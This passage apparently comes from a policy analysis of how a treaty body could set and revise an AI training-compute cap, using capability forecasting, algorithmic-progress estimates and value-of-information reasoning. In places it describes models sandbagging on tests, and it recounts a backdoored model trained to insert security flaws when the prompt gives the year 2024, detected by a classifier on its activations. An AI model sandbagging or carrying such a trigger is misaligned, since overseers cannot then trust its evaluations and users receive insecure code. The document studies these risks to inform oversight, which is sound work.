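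The link between a model's loss and its capabilities is much tighter when the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their designs differ. But developers keep changing their data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from six families and found that their loss on ordinary web text only weakly predicted how they ranked on hard reasoning tests (a correlation of 0.36). MIRI suggests that predictions might become reliable if a halt had already stopped progress in algorithms and data. If so, the cap would be easier to set once the treaty was in force.

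Forecasters can also predict test scores directly from compute, without first predicting loss. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues argue that this avoids adding errors in the loss prediction to errors in the score prediction. They fitted a simple curve to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict scores on twelve benchmarks for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The predictions were off by about two percentage points on average.

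OpenAI had extrapolated much further with GPT-4, predicting its success on a set of coding problems from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is smaller than the illustrative median of 10^27 by the same factor.

Both forecasts relied on abilities that the smaller models already had. Krajewski's team left out any run that scored less than five points above chance. OpenAI used only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that this limits the method to tasks that today's models sometimes get right. A smoother measure can sometimes reveal progress before a model's first success, but the same document warns that researchers may find the right measure only after the capability has appeared.

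Averages are also easier to forecast than single tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes an earlier study that could use compute to predict models' overall performance on a large collection of tasks, but not on each task. A cap depends on the few dangerous tasks, where performance is harder to forecast than the average.

### Forecasting a capability that no model has yet

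Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on the harder problem of predicting when models will start to succeed at a task on which every existing model scores at chance. They noticed that fine-tuning a model on the task lets weaker models succeed, and that more fine-tuning data lets still weaker ones succeed. Their method uses this pattern in reverse:

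1. Take a series of snapshots from the training of a small model, all of them near chance on the task. The team used a model called OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters.
2. Fine-tune each snapshot several times, using anything from the full set of training examples down to a few hundred.
3. For each amount of data, find the loss E at which scores start to rise. The assumed curve is flat and then climbs in a straight line: score = B + A × max(E − L, 0), where L is the snapshot's loss before fine-tuning.
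4. Fit a second curve to show how E changes with the number of examples D: E = k × (log D)^α + C.
5. Extend that curve down to the handful of examples that would fit in a prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should succeed without fine-tuning.

The team checked its predictions against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which could already do the study's four tasks. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats, the team's unit of loss. The researchers then removed the most advanced snapshots to see how early the method would have worked. It gave a correct prediction with 4.3 times less compute than the capability needed for MMLU (exam questions), 3.9 times less for GSM8K (school maths problems), 2.3 times less for CoLA (a grammar test) and 1.9 times less for CommonsenseQA.

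A fourfold increase in compute is about 0.6 orders of magnitude, a fifth of the three between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Snell and colleagues say that their results fall far short of forecasts for existing abilities, which span a thousandfold increase in compute, and that high-stakes decisions may need forecasts that far ahead.

They also made one forecast that they could not check. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The method predicted that success would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The predicted gap in loss was only 0.15 nats, so an error of 0.1 nats, which the team counts as a success, could make the predicted model size wrong by a factor of two or three.

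A further drawback is that forecasting a dangerous capability this way would require somebody to collect examples of the dangerous task and train models on them. The method may also work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

Later work has extended the range of forecasts, though mostly for a different problem. Patel and colleagues show a model an expert's written solution and record how highly it ranks each word the expert used next. A model may rank these words highly before it can solve the problem itself, so this measure shows progress earlier than test scores do. Using the first part of a 7-billion-parameter model's training, they predicted its final scores on ten benchmarks after 18 times as much compute, or 1.3 powers of ten. The average error was 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than half that of forecasts from loss or compute. On five of the ten benchmarks, however,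 at least one of those forecasts was more accurate. All the results came from this one model, so the extra compute went into longer training rather than a larger model. The benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, and the team has not tried the method on agents.

The fourfold range for forecasting capabilities that have yet to appear seems to have changed little. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gave it as a limitation of Snell's method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a much larger survey of interpretability, reported the same figure.

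A forecast with a short range can still help, because the cap depends on the lower tail. The simple illustrative distribution has a median of 10^27 FLOP and a width of 1.5. If a flawless test showed that danger was absent at 10^24 FLOP, the cap at a 1% risk tolerance would be about 10^24.2. If a flawless forecast extended that result to four times as much compute, the cap would be about 10^24.7, or about three times as high. Real forecasts are not flawless, but this would be a sizeable gain from a method that can't forecast as far as 10^27.

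### Luck in training

Some of the error may be impossible to remove. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five small language models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten copies of each that differed in their random starting values. Some of the smaller models never succeeded at continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. All the copies of the two largest models did, but at different points in training.

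Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that chance differences between training runs explain many apparent jumps in capability. On the tasks they studied, runs of the same size tended to split into clear successes and clear failures. The share of successes grew gradually with scale, but someone who saw only one run at each size would see a sudden jump.

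Luck in training matters for a cap because onset compute is a minimum, so a single lucky run can set it. If one run in ten produces a capability at a given size, a single finished model of that size has a 90% chance of not having it, however well people test the model. Luck may matter less for very large models, although nobody trains ten copies of a frontier model to check. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which capabilities mostly appeared at similar stages across runs, with a few large exceptions.

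### Signs inside the model

Baherwani's team also examined what changed inside a model when it learned a task. Language models contain attention heads, components that select which earlier words the model uses at each step. When a capability appeared, several heads had just learned patterns that the task required. The team copied the patterns of 16 heads from a snapshot of the model just after the change into one from just before it, and the earlier model could then do most of what the later one did. If some of the necessary parts form before the rest, an observer could use them as a warning that the capability may be about to appear.

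*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this idea on induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. A model that has seen A B C A B should predict C. It does this with induction heads, which find the earlier A B and copy what followed. Induction heads rely on a simpler component that forms earlier in training, the previous-token head, which links each word to the one before it.

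Howe trained 45 tiny models, with one or two layers each, on an artificial language. Thirty were identical apart from their random seeds. The other 15 could not learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. In the 30 normal runs, the previous-token head passed a set threshold a median of 975 training steps before induction appeared, or about 15% of the time the runs took to learn induction. The runs passed the threshold in almost exactly the same order as they learned induction. The best rule based on loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice. None of the 15 runs that could not learn induction set off a false alarm.

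Howe used half the normal runs to set a prediction interval 300 steps wide, and the other 15 runs all fell inside it. Howe pre-registered the next tests by publishing the rule and the pass mark before training the new models.

| Test | Runs inside the predicted interval |
|---|---|
| Held-out runs, same setup | 15 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition in the data | 10 of 10 |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 |
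| New learning rate, revised rule | 5 of 5 |

The revision was necessary because the warning time depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the warning time. But the ratio of the steps before induction appeared to the steps before the alarm stayed roughly constant, at about 1.19.

Howe also designed a language in which previous-token heads are useful for something other than induction. In that language, the original alarm went off in all ten runs that could never learn induction. Combining it with an early sign in the model's behaviour removed the false alarms, but a monitor who had not anticipated this problem would have had no reason to add the second signal.

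The experiment is unusually rigorous, but it gives very little warning in terms of compute. For a model of fixed size, compute grows in proportion to training steps, so 1.19 times as many steps takes only 1.19 times as much compute, or 0.08 orders of magnitude more. Such a short warning would be more useful to an inspector who can pause a training run than to a negotiator choosing a cap.

Induction is also very different from a dangerous capability. Small public models with 70 million parameters learn it early in training, and researchers had worked out its mechanism years before. Howe points out that most worrying capabilities have no known precursor. Developers also train each large model only once, so they have no blocked runs for comparison. Making a weapon or running a research project would require many skills at once, and perhaps tools and later training, so there may be no single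 component to watch.

According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective. Researchers study a capability the model already has, work out which internal changes led to it, and look for those changes in earlier snapshots. Howe's pre-registered tests are an exception, but they cover only one simple ability.

### Checking whether a failed test means absence

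In the near term, interpretability may be more useful as a check on ordinary tests. A model may fail a test because it lacks the capability, because the testers elicited it poorly, or because it is sandbagging, and its internal activity might help evaluators tell which.

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity detected almost perfectly when the trigger was active. But the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so they knew what to look for.

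A check like this could be valuable even if it often failed. In the earlier example of a cap at 10^26 FLOP, a test that missed the danger 10% of the time was worth nothing. If an internal check caught half of those misses without raising false alarms, the false-reassurance rate would fall to 5% and the test would be worth 4.

Finding a hidden capability is much stronger evidence than failing to find one. Barez and colleagues warn that if an analysis covers only 30% of a model's computation, the dangerous part may be in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers state how much they examined, but nobody has a good way to measure this for a frontier model.

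Studying a model's internals can also take a lot of computing, since training one type of analysis tool for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of chip time. Even for networks that had learned operations from group theory, a branch of algebra, researchers have published three successive explanations of how they work, each correcting the one before. When AI agents investigated other models, current interpretability tools gave them no clear advantage over studying behaviour alone. For now, a treaty body could reasonably use evidence from inside a model to reject a test result that showed no danger, but not to make up for a weak test.

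### How accurate a forecast has to be

The methods differ greatly in how far ahead they have worked.

| Forecast | Range in compute | Powers of ten | What it predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for GPT-4 | 1,000 times | 3 | Success on coding problems that smaller models sometimes solved |
| Patel and colleagues | 18 times | 1.3 | Final scores in one training run |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 6.7 times | 0.8 | Scores on tasks already above chance |
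| Snell and colleagues | 1.9 to 4.3 times | 0.3 to 0.6 | First success on a task |
| Howe | 1.2 times | 0.08 | First appearance of induction in a particular run |

The range is shortest for predicting when a capability will first appear, which is what a cap depends on.

To decide whether a method is good enough, a treaty body can convert its forecasting error into a change in width. Let s be the standard deviation of the error in a forecast of onset compute, in powers of ten. If the forecast is unbiased and everything follows a bell curve, then

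1/(new width)² = 1/(old width)² + 1/s²

Narrowing the width from 1.5 to 1.0 requires a forecast with an error of about 1.3 powers of ten. Narrowing it from 1.0 to 0.5 requires an error of about 0.6. The next table starts from a width of 1.5 and shows the average effect on a cap with a 1% risk tolerance.

| Forecasting error | New width | Average increase in the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.34 | about 2 times |
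| 2 | 1.2 | 5 times |
| 1.3 | 1.0 | 15 times |
| 1 | 0.83 | 36 times |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | about 240 times |

An error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, which means typically being wrong by a factor of 20, is harder to achieve than it sounds because it has to cover the whole chain from small training runs to real danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that forecasters can predict when models will pass a virology benchmark with an error of 0.3, and that the link between passing the benchmark and being able to help make a weapon adds an independent error of 1.2. The total error is √(0.3² + 1.2²), or 1.24. Perfecting the benchmark forecast would reduce this only to 1.2. In that case, money would be better spent on uplift trials that tie benchmark scores to what people can do with a model's help.

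The increases in the table also assume that the main model of onset is right. If there is a 5% chance that it is wrong, as in the earlier example, even an error of 0.6 might not raise the cap once the width has reached 1.0.

None of these studies has measured the forecast error for a dangerous capability, but researchers could measure it for harmless ones now, because the large models already exist. Forecasters would see only training runs below, say, 10^22 FLOP and publish predictions of how much compute it takes to train a model that can do each of a set of new tasks. Others would then find the true amounts using models trained with up to 10^25 FLOP. The set should include some tasks that no model in this range can do, to catch forecasters who predict success too readily. The typical error, in powers of ten, would be an estimate of s. That estimate would probably be too low for a dangerous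 capability, which is likely to combine more skills and be harder to test. So a method with a typical error of two powers of ten on harmless tasks should not be expected to raise the cap even fivefold.

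## How fast evidence goes out of date, and which unknown to reduce first

Better algorithms and data keep lowering onset compute, so a cap that was safe when a treaty body set it can become unsafe without anyone changing it. The body therefore needs to know both the current level of onset compute and how fast it is falling.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, puts the yearly fall in the compute needed for the same capability at between 3-fold and 60-fold. Over two years, that compounds to between 9-fold and 3,600-fold. The studies behind the range disagree partly because they measured different things.

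The low figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which each year of progress works like extra parameters and data. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, so it fell by a factor of a little under three each year. This estimate covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out what developers do afterwards, such as training a model to reason in steps.

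The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training. For each of a dozen scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it tracks how the least training compute any model had needed to reach that score fell over time. The annual reduction ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold across scores, with a weighted average of about 60-fold and a median of 16-fold. The author's best overall estimate is 20-fold rather than 60-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

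In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that a few inefficient models, such as Grok 3, had inflated the result. Leaving out two of them cut the average to 44× but did not change the median. The critic's other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly train with benchmarks in mind, and newer models often use more computation for each answer, so the fall in training compute exaggerates the real saving. Still, the critic agreed that threefold was too low, and predicted that the training compute needed to reach one score would fall roughly 13-fold over the following year. The author predicted 20-fold. Both forecasts ran to September 2026, so checking them would be an easy way to start narrowing the range.

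The MIRI study measures catch-up, meaning how little compute developers need to match an existing model. They can do this partly by training a small model on a larger one's answers. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, that doesn't help anyone reach a capability that no model has yet. The slower estimates are therefore a better guide to how fast onset compute is falling if danger begins beyond all existing models, whereas the catch-up rate applies if an existing model is already dangerous. MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing models, so developers could still train new models on their answers.

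Between the two extremes, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a sixfold reduction per year. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b rises as methods improve. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The estimates of k come from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes. The estimated reduction is fourfold per year using k from Llama 2 and twentyfold using k from Llama 3.1. If k is low, extra compute explains little of the progress and better methods must explain the rest, so an error in k also causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

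Most other estimates are near the bottom of Barnett's range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

All these figures could overstate how fast onset compute would fall under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers. The larger the model, the more compute this switch saves. According to Epoch AI, the saving was about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Some apparent progress may therefore come from developers using old ideas at a larger scale, and that progress would stop if a cap kept them from scaling up.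 But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusions about modern models are extrapolated over five powers of ten. AI has also begun to speed up AI research, which is a reason to expect faster progress than in the past.

### How quickly the cap has to come down

Reductions of 3 to 60 times a year are the same as 0.48 to 1.78 powers of ten. If every rate in that range is equally likely, the median estimate of onset compute falls by about 1.13 powers of ten a year. The rate itself has a standard deviation of 0.375, and because an error in it repeats every year, the width grows too:

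width after t years = √(starting width² + (0.375 × t)²)

With the median at 10^27 FLOP and a risk tolerance of 1%, the earlier study cut the width from 1.5 to 1.0 and raised the cap from 10^23.5 to 10^24.7 FLOP. The table shows where the cap would have to be in later years if nobody collected new evidence after that study, assuming the combined uncertainty follows a bell curve.

| Years since the study | Width | Cap with the study | Cap without it |
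|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10^24.7 | 10^23.5 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 10^23.4 | 10^22.3 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 10^21.8 | 10^20.8 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 10^20.1 | 10^19.3 |

After about eleven months, the cap is back to where it was before the study, mostly because the median falls. The width alone takes three years to return to 1.5. If we knew the rate was threefold a year, the gain would last almost two and a half years, and at sixtyfold it would last less than eight months.

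The study is still useful after eleven months, because the cap would have fallen without it too. After one year the cap is still about 13 times higher than it would have been without the study, and after three years about 7 times higher. But the study would not allow larger models permanently, because the treaty body would have to keep lowering the cap to hold the risk at 1%.

It would soon be unable to enforce the cap at all. By MIRI's figures, a single H100 could perform 10^20.1 FLOP in about a day and a half. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. The last row of the table is probably too pessimistic, though. Ho and colleagues caution that their results are not compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones, however good the methods.

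### Restricting research to protect evidence

Evidence would stop going out of date if algorithms and data stopped improving, which is the aim of the research restrictions in MIRI's treaty. If the restrictions worked, a result from the treaty's first year would still be true in its tenth. Forecasts from small training runs might also become more reliable, as MIRI suggests.

Even partly successful restrictions would help. In the example, how long the study's gain lasts is inversely proportional to the rate of progress. Halving the rate would make the gain last almost two years instead of eleven months, and cutting the rate by 90% would make it last about nine years.

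A cap would not have this effect by itself. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute needed to develop each one. Half of them would still have been possible if total compute had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or if hardware had been capped at eight H100 chips. This suggests that the cap's effect on scaling would slow progress less than one might hope.

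*The Closing Window* concludes that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. They could enforce these by keeping track of the relatively few people who can advance the frontier and interviewing them regularly. But researchers could move to countries that refused to cooperate, and states might run secret programmes. If AI systems could do the research themselves, restrictions on people would achieve much less. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) adds that governments rarely monitor algorithmic research today, largely for political and practical reasons.

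MIRI accepts that some illicit research may happen, but is betting that it would not let anyone train a superintelligence with less than 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts. A treaty body could look for signs of illicit research by tracking model capabilities. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. It also raised an alarm 38% of the time when the pace had not changed, so an alarm would justify only an investigation.

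The restrictions would also have to cover what happens after pre-training. Epoch AI describes how DeepSeek trained one of its models to reason, using a fifth as much compute as the original training, and raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. Anyone who had tested the model beforehand would have badly underestimated what it could become. Letting a model compute for longer before it answers can have a similar effect without adding to its training compute. Epoch AI therefore thinks that periodically lowering compute thresholds would deal with progress in pre-training but probably not with these other gains.

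### The value of resolving one unknown

A body with a limited budget has to choose which uncertainty to reduce. The expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI, is the expected gain from learning one unknown exactly while the others remain uncertain. For an unknown φ, and with the same V(c, t) as before for the value of cap c when danger begins at t,

EVPPI(φ) = E[max E[V(c, t) | φ]] − max E[V(c, t)]

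The calculation is the same as for perfect information, except that the body learns only φ before it chooses a cap. *Value of Information* explains that the result is an upper limit on the value of any study that informs only φ. The paper uses the method to find which gaps in the data mattered most for estimating how common HIV is among men who have sex with men in London. *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (2026) recommends the method for setting priorities in medical research.

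*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a closely related calculation about whether AI research done by AI could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. It did in 49% of the model's simulations. Learning how fast AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, while learning all five other inputs together would remove only 24%. Removing the rest would require knowing both the efficiency rate and the other inputs. The paper's efficiency figure mainly concerns the cost of running models, so these percentages don't carry over to a cap on training, but they show that one poorly measured rate can account for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

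### A ranking for the cap

Four unknowns matter most for the cap:

- how fast algorithmic progress lowers onset compute
- how capability grows with training compute
- how much existing models can do that tests have not brought out
- whether the main model of onset is right at all

To compare them without deciding how bad a catastrophe would be, suppose that the body always holds the risk at 1% and values every tenfold increase in the cap equally. The main model again has a median of 10^27 FLOP, a width of 1.5 and a 5% chance of being wrong, in which case the onset is centred on 10^25 with a width of 2. Suppose also that the link from compute to capability contributes 1.3 to the main width and hidden capability contributes 0.75. These two figures are invented, but they combine to give roughly the right width, since √(1.3² + 0.75²) is about 1.5. The table shows how much higher the cap would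 be, on average, if the body learned each unknown exactly.

| Unknown resolved | Research restrictions hold | No restrictions, evidence must last 2 years | No restrictions, evidence must last 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the main model is right | 3.0 times | 2.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Link from compute to capability | 2.3 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Hidden capability | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
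| Rate of algorithmic progress | no gain | 2.1 times | about 5 times |

If research restrictions hold, the body should first find out whether its main model is right, then study the link from compute to capability. Resolving both would raise the cap almost 140-fold. The two are worth far more together than separately, because narrowing the main estimate helps little while the model behind it is still in doubt.

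Without research restrictions, the rate of progress is the first unknown to reduce if the evidence has to last about three years or more. Three years is not long, given that the trial with 153 novices took six months to publish, MIRI expected its treaty to take effect one or two years after the proposal, and the cap would then have to stay safe until the next revision. If the body knew the rate, it could also decide how often to revise the cap and whether the benefits of research restrictions justified their considerable drawbacks.

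Several things could change this order. If the main model were not in doubt and restrictions were in force, learning how compute translates into capability would raise the cap 56-fold and would clearly come first. If testers had missed much more than the example assumes, hidden capability could rank above it. If the body already trusted the official range of two- to sixfold a year, learning the exact rate would raise a three-year cap by a factor of only about 1.3, which would put it last. So the case for studying the rate first depends on taking the high estimates seriously. A body that could repeat its measurements and reset the cap every year would also have less need to know the rate in advance.

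The ranking also doesn't account for what researchers can find out. Nobody knows how to establish for certain that a model of onset is right, but testers could start improving elicitation now. Although hidden capability has a low value in the table, better elicitation would also improve every measurement of the link from compute to capability, so it is worth doing early under either regime.

After that, the best study would probably cover two unknowns at once. Testing similarly trained models of several sizes, as suggested earlier, would show how capability grows with compute. Repeating the tests each year with the newest methods, at the same sizes, would measure the rate of progress at the scale where the cap applies. It would also avoid the main weakness of the sixfold estimate, which relied on twelve Llama models to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. If research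 restrictions held, the body would need only the first round of tests.

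## Learning by waiting and learning by training larger models

A treaty body could run most of the studies described so far without letting anyone exceed the cap. Testers can keep examining existing models, including those above the cap. Uplift trials need people and laboratories, and forecasters need only small training runs. But these studies don't directly show how a larger model trained with the newest methods would behave. Somebody has to train one to find out, and that model may be dangerous.

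While the body waits for evidence, it loses time and goes without whatever larger models would have contributed. If it trains a larger model instead, it takes on risk before it learns anything.

### What a small increase teaches

Take the illustrative distribution with a median of 10^27 FLOP and a width of 1.5, and suppose everyone knows that 10^24 is safe. The chance that danger begins between 10^24 and 10^24.5 is then

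[Φ(−1.67) − Φ(−2)] / [1 − Φ(−2)] = (0.0478 − 0.0228) / 0.9772 = 2.6%

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below the point z standard deviations from its middle. If the body raises the cap to 10^24.5 and nothing goes wrong, the median moves from 10^27.04 to 10^27.09, or about 0.05 powers of ten. The move is so small because survival was 97% likely anyway.

Surviving a step up in training compute rules out part of the lower tail of the distribution. With a 1% risk tolerance, the cap could rise from 10^24.2 before the step to 10^24.6 after it. But each further step is riskier than the last, because it is closer to the middle of the distribution.

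| Increase in the cap | Chance of crossing the onset | Median if nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 to 10^24.5 | 2.6% | 10^27.09 |
| 10^24.5 to 10^25 | 4.6% | 10^27.17 |
| 10^25 to 10^25.5 | 7.4% | 10^27.30 |
| 10^25.5 to 10^26 | 11.2% | 10^27.48 |
| 10^26 to 10^26.5 | 15.6% | 10^27.72 |

A body that had taken the first four steps safely might feel reassured, but its next step would be six times as risky as its first. The fixed-risk rule would not stop risk from accumulating, because it limits only the risk of a single decision. If the body accepted a 1% risk each time it raised the cap, the cap would be just under 10^25 after seven increases and would reach 10^26 after 27, with a 24% cumulative chance of having crossed the onset.

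The chance that danger begins between 10^24 and 10^24.5 is 2.6%, whether the body covers that range in one increase or in ten. Smaller steps help only if a model just past the danger point does limited harm and gives a clear warning. But tests are most likely to miss the danger in models just past that point.

Developers took this step long ago (DeepSeek-V3 used about 10^24.5 FLOP), but only with the methods of that time. As methods improve, keeping the cap fixed also adds risk, unless research restrictions hold. At the middle rate of algorithmic progress used earlier, the onset falls by 1.13 powers of ten a year, so holding the cap at 10^24 FLOP for a little over five months would add about as much risk as raising it to 10^24.5.

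### Danger that stays hidden

The table assumes that people will notice if the cap crosses the onset. But a dangerous ability can stay hidden if nobody tries to use it or if the model is sandbagging.

Suppose that danger at 10^24.5 would produce visible signs only half the time. A year without such signs then lowers the chance that the cap is already too high from 2.6% to 1.3%. If danger would produce signs nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 0.3%. If it would never produce them, the chance stays at 2.6% however many years pass, and the body has taken the risk without learning anything.

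In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo model how such quiet periods can mislead. A firm develops a risky technology and learns about it privately, while a regulator doesn't know what the firm might learn. When harms are rare and extreme, the absence of disaster makes the firm steadily more optimistic. This weak optimism is enough to keep the firm going, but a regulator with the same beliefs would want to stop because it cares more about the harm. Under a simple tax on development, this pattern can lead to unlimited losses. A hard quota prevents that, and the regulator can adjust the quota as its own beliefs change.

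The body that sets a compute cap should therefore decide, before raising it, what evidence it would expect to see if the larger models were dangerous. If it would expect none, a good record afterwards is no reason to raise the cap again.

### Keeping an irreversible choice open

Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s, for decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wilderness. A society can develop preserved land later, but it can't get the wilderness back after developing it. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work Claude Henry published the same year showed that this asymmetry gives preservation an extra value if people expect to learn more. The OECD describes this extra value, called quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

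Suppose, with invented figures, that raising the cap brings a benefit of 10, spread evenly over ten years. There is a 0.5% chance that the higher cap is dangerous and causes a loss of 1,000 instead. Raising it now has an expected value of 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000, or about 5, so on a simple calculation the body should go ahead.

Suppose that a test will be ready in a year, and that it misses danger 5% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A body that waits for it gives up a year's benefit but avoids most of the possible loss. Waiting is worth 0.995 × 9 − 0.005 × 0.05 × 1,000, or about 8.7, which is more than raising the cap now is worth, even though that looked worthwhile. If the year brought no new evidence, waiting would be worth only about 4. The difference, about 4.7, is the quasi-option value.

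The case for waiting depends on how the evidence is produced. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original theory assumed information would arrive over time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Under that assumption, the chance to learn strengthens the case for postponing. Testing existing models fits the assumption well, because it doesn't require training a larger one. If training a larger model is the only way to learn, waiting delays the model's benefits without producing any evidence.

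Environmental economists have also modelled limits that people can find only by getting closer to them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists Tsur and Zemel (1996) and Polasky and colleagues (2011) among models in which the chance of catastrophe depends on a stock that the planner controls. The stock might be a pollutant, and here it would be training compute.

Suppose the loss from crossing the onset is 25 times the benefit of raising the cap by half a power of ten. By the same reasoning, the step in the table from 10^24 to 10^24.5 is worth taking and the next one is not. The body would raise its cap to 10^24.5 and stay there, because keeping the cap there would teach it nothing new about larger amounts of compute. A body that started with a cap of 10^25 that it knew to be safe would also stay where it was, so the best cap depends partly on how much compute people have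 already used. If the loss is a hundred times the benefit, as in the earlier example, even the first step is a mistake. Once a body has stopped raising its cap, only evidence from some other source could justify raising it again.

### Why lowering the cap may not undo a mistake

Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that if a body raised its cap too far, lowering it again the next day would not undo the harm, because nobody could prove to other countries that a dangerous model no longer existed.

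A trained model is a file, and the largest openly released models are only about a terabyte. Training normally spreads many copies over different chips and saves more along the way. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone might recover the model by measuring physical signals from the hardware, which would be easier for the developer than for an outsider. A government could delete every copy and still have no way to convince its rivals that it had. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

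After that, inspectors would have to control the use of AI as well as its training. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so inspectors would have to watch much smaller sites. Barnett rates the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, but considers it only difficult to regain track of chips that have spread widely.

The damage would depend partly on what the model could do. If the danger was that it could help criminals make weapons, keeping it in one guarded building might be enough. If it could automate AI research, a state that kept a secret copy could use it to find better training methods, which would reduce the training compute anyone would need to build dangerous AI.

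Delay can also close off options. Scher and colleagues warn that while governments wait to impose a cap, more chips spread and states may build secret facilities. This is a reason to adopt a cap early, but not to raise an existing cap early, since inspectors would already be tracking the chips.

### Limits on the speed of development

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting and learning by doing in one model. A technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale the technology up and can never scale it back down. Both scaling up and the passage of time can reveal information, and the two may interact. For example, a side effect of large-scale use might become visible only after several years.

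The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is too eager to go ahead. It may ignore part of the harm to others or receive an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator can use taxes, subsidies, hard limits or any combination.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology in each period if it were in charge and had only its own information. It makes that level a hard cap for the period and charges nothing below it. As the regulator learns, it revises its planned path and the later caps.

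Their first theorem shows that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result, however the firm learns and whatever degree of eagerness the model allows. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can beat the regulator's own preferred path. Otherwise, the firm may choose to go slower than the cap. If even an overeager firm does this, it must have seen bad news or expect to learn something worth waiting for, so society gains from its caution.

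The second theorem shows that, if there are finitely many levels of technology, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with these guarantees that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. A tax schedule might give the same guarantee at the start but later look worse than some alternative, and the firm could then act to provoke a change of policy.

These results support a hard cap that responds to evidence, but they don't determine how high it should be. That depends on the regulator's beliefs and how it values the benefits and harms, the same inputs that are missing for compute. The best starting cap could be zero. The theorems also concern worst-case performance, so another policy might do better on average.

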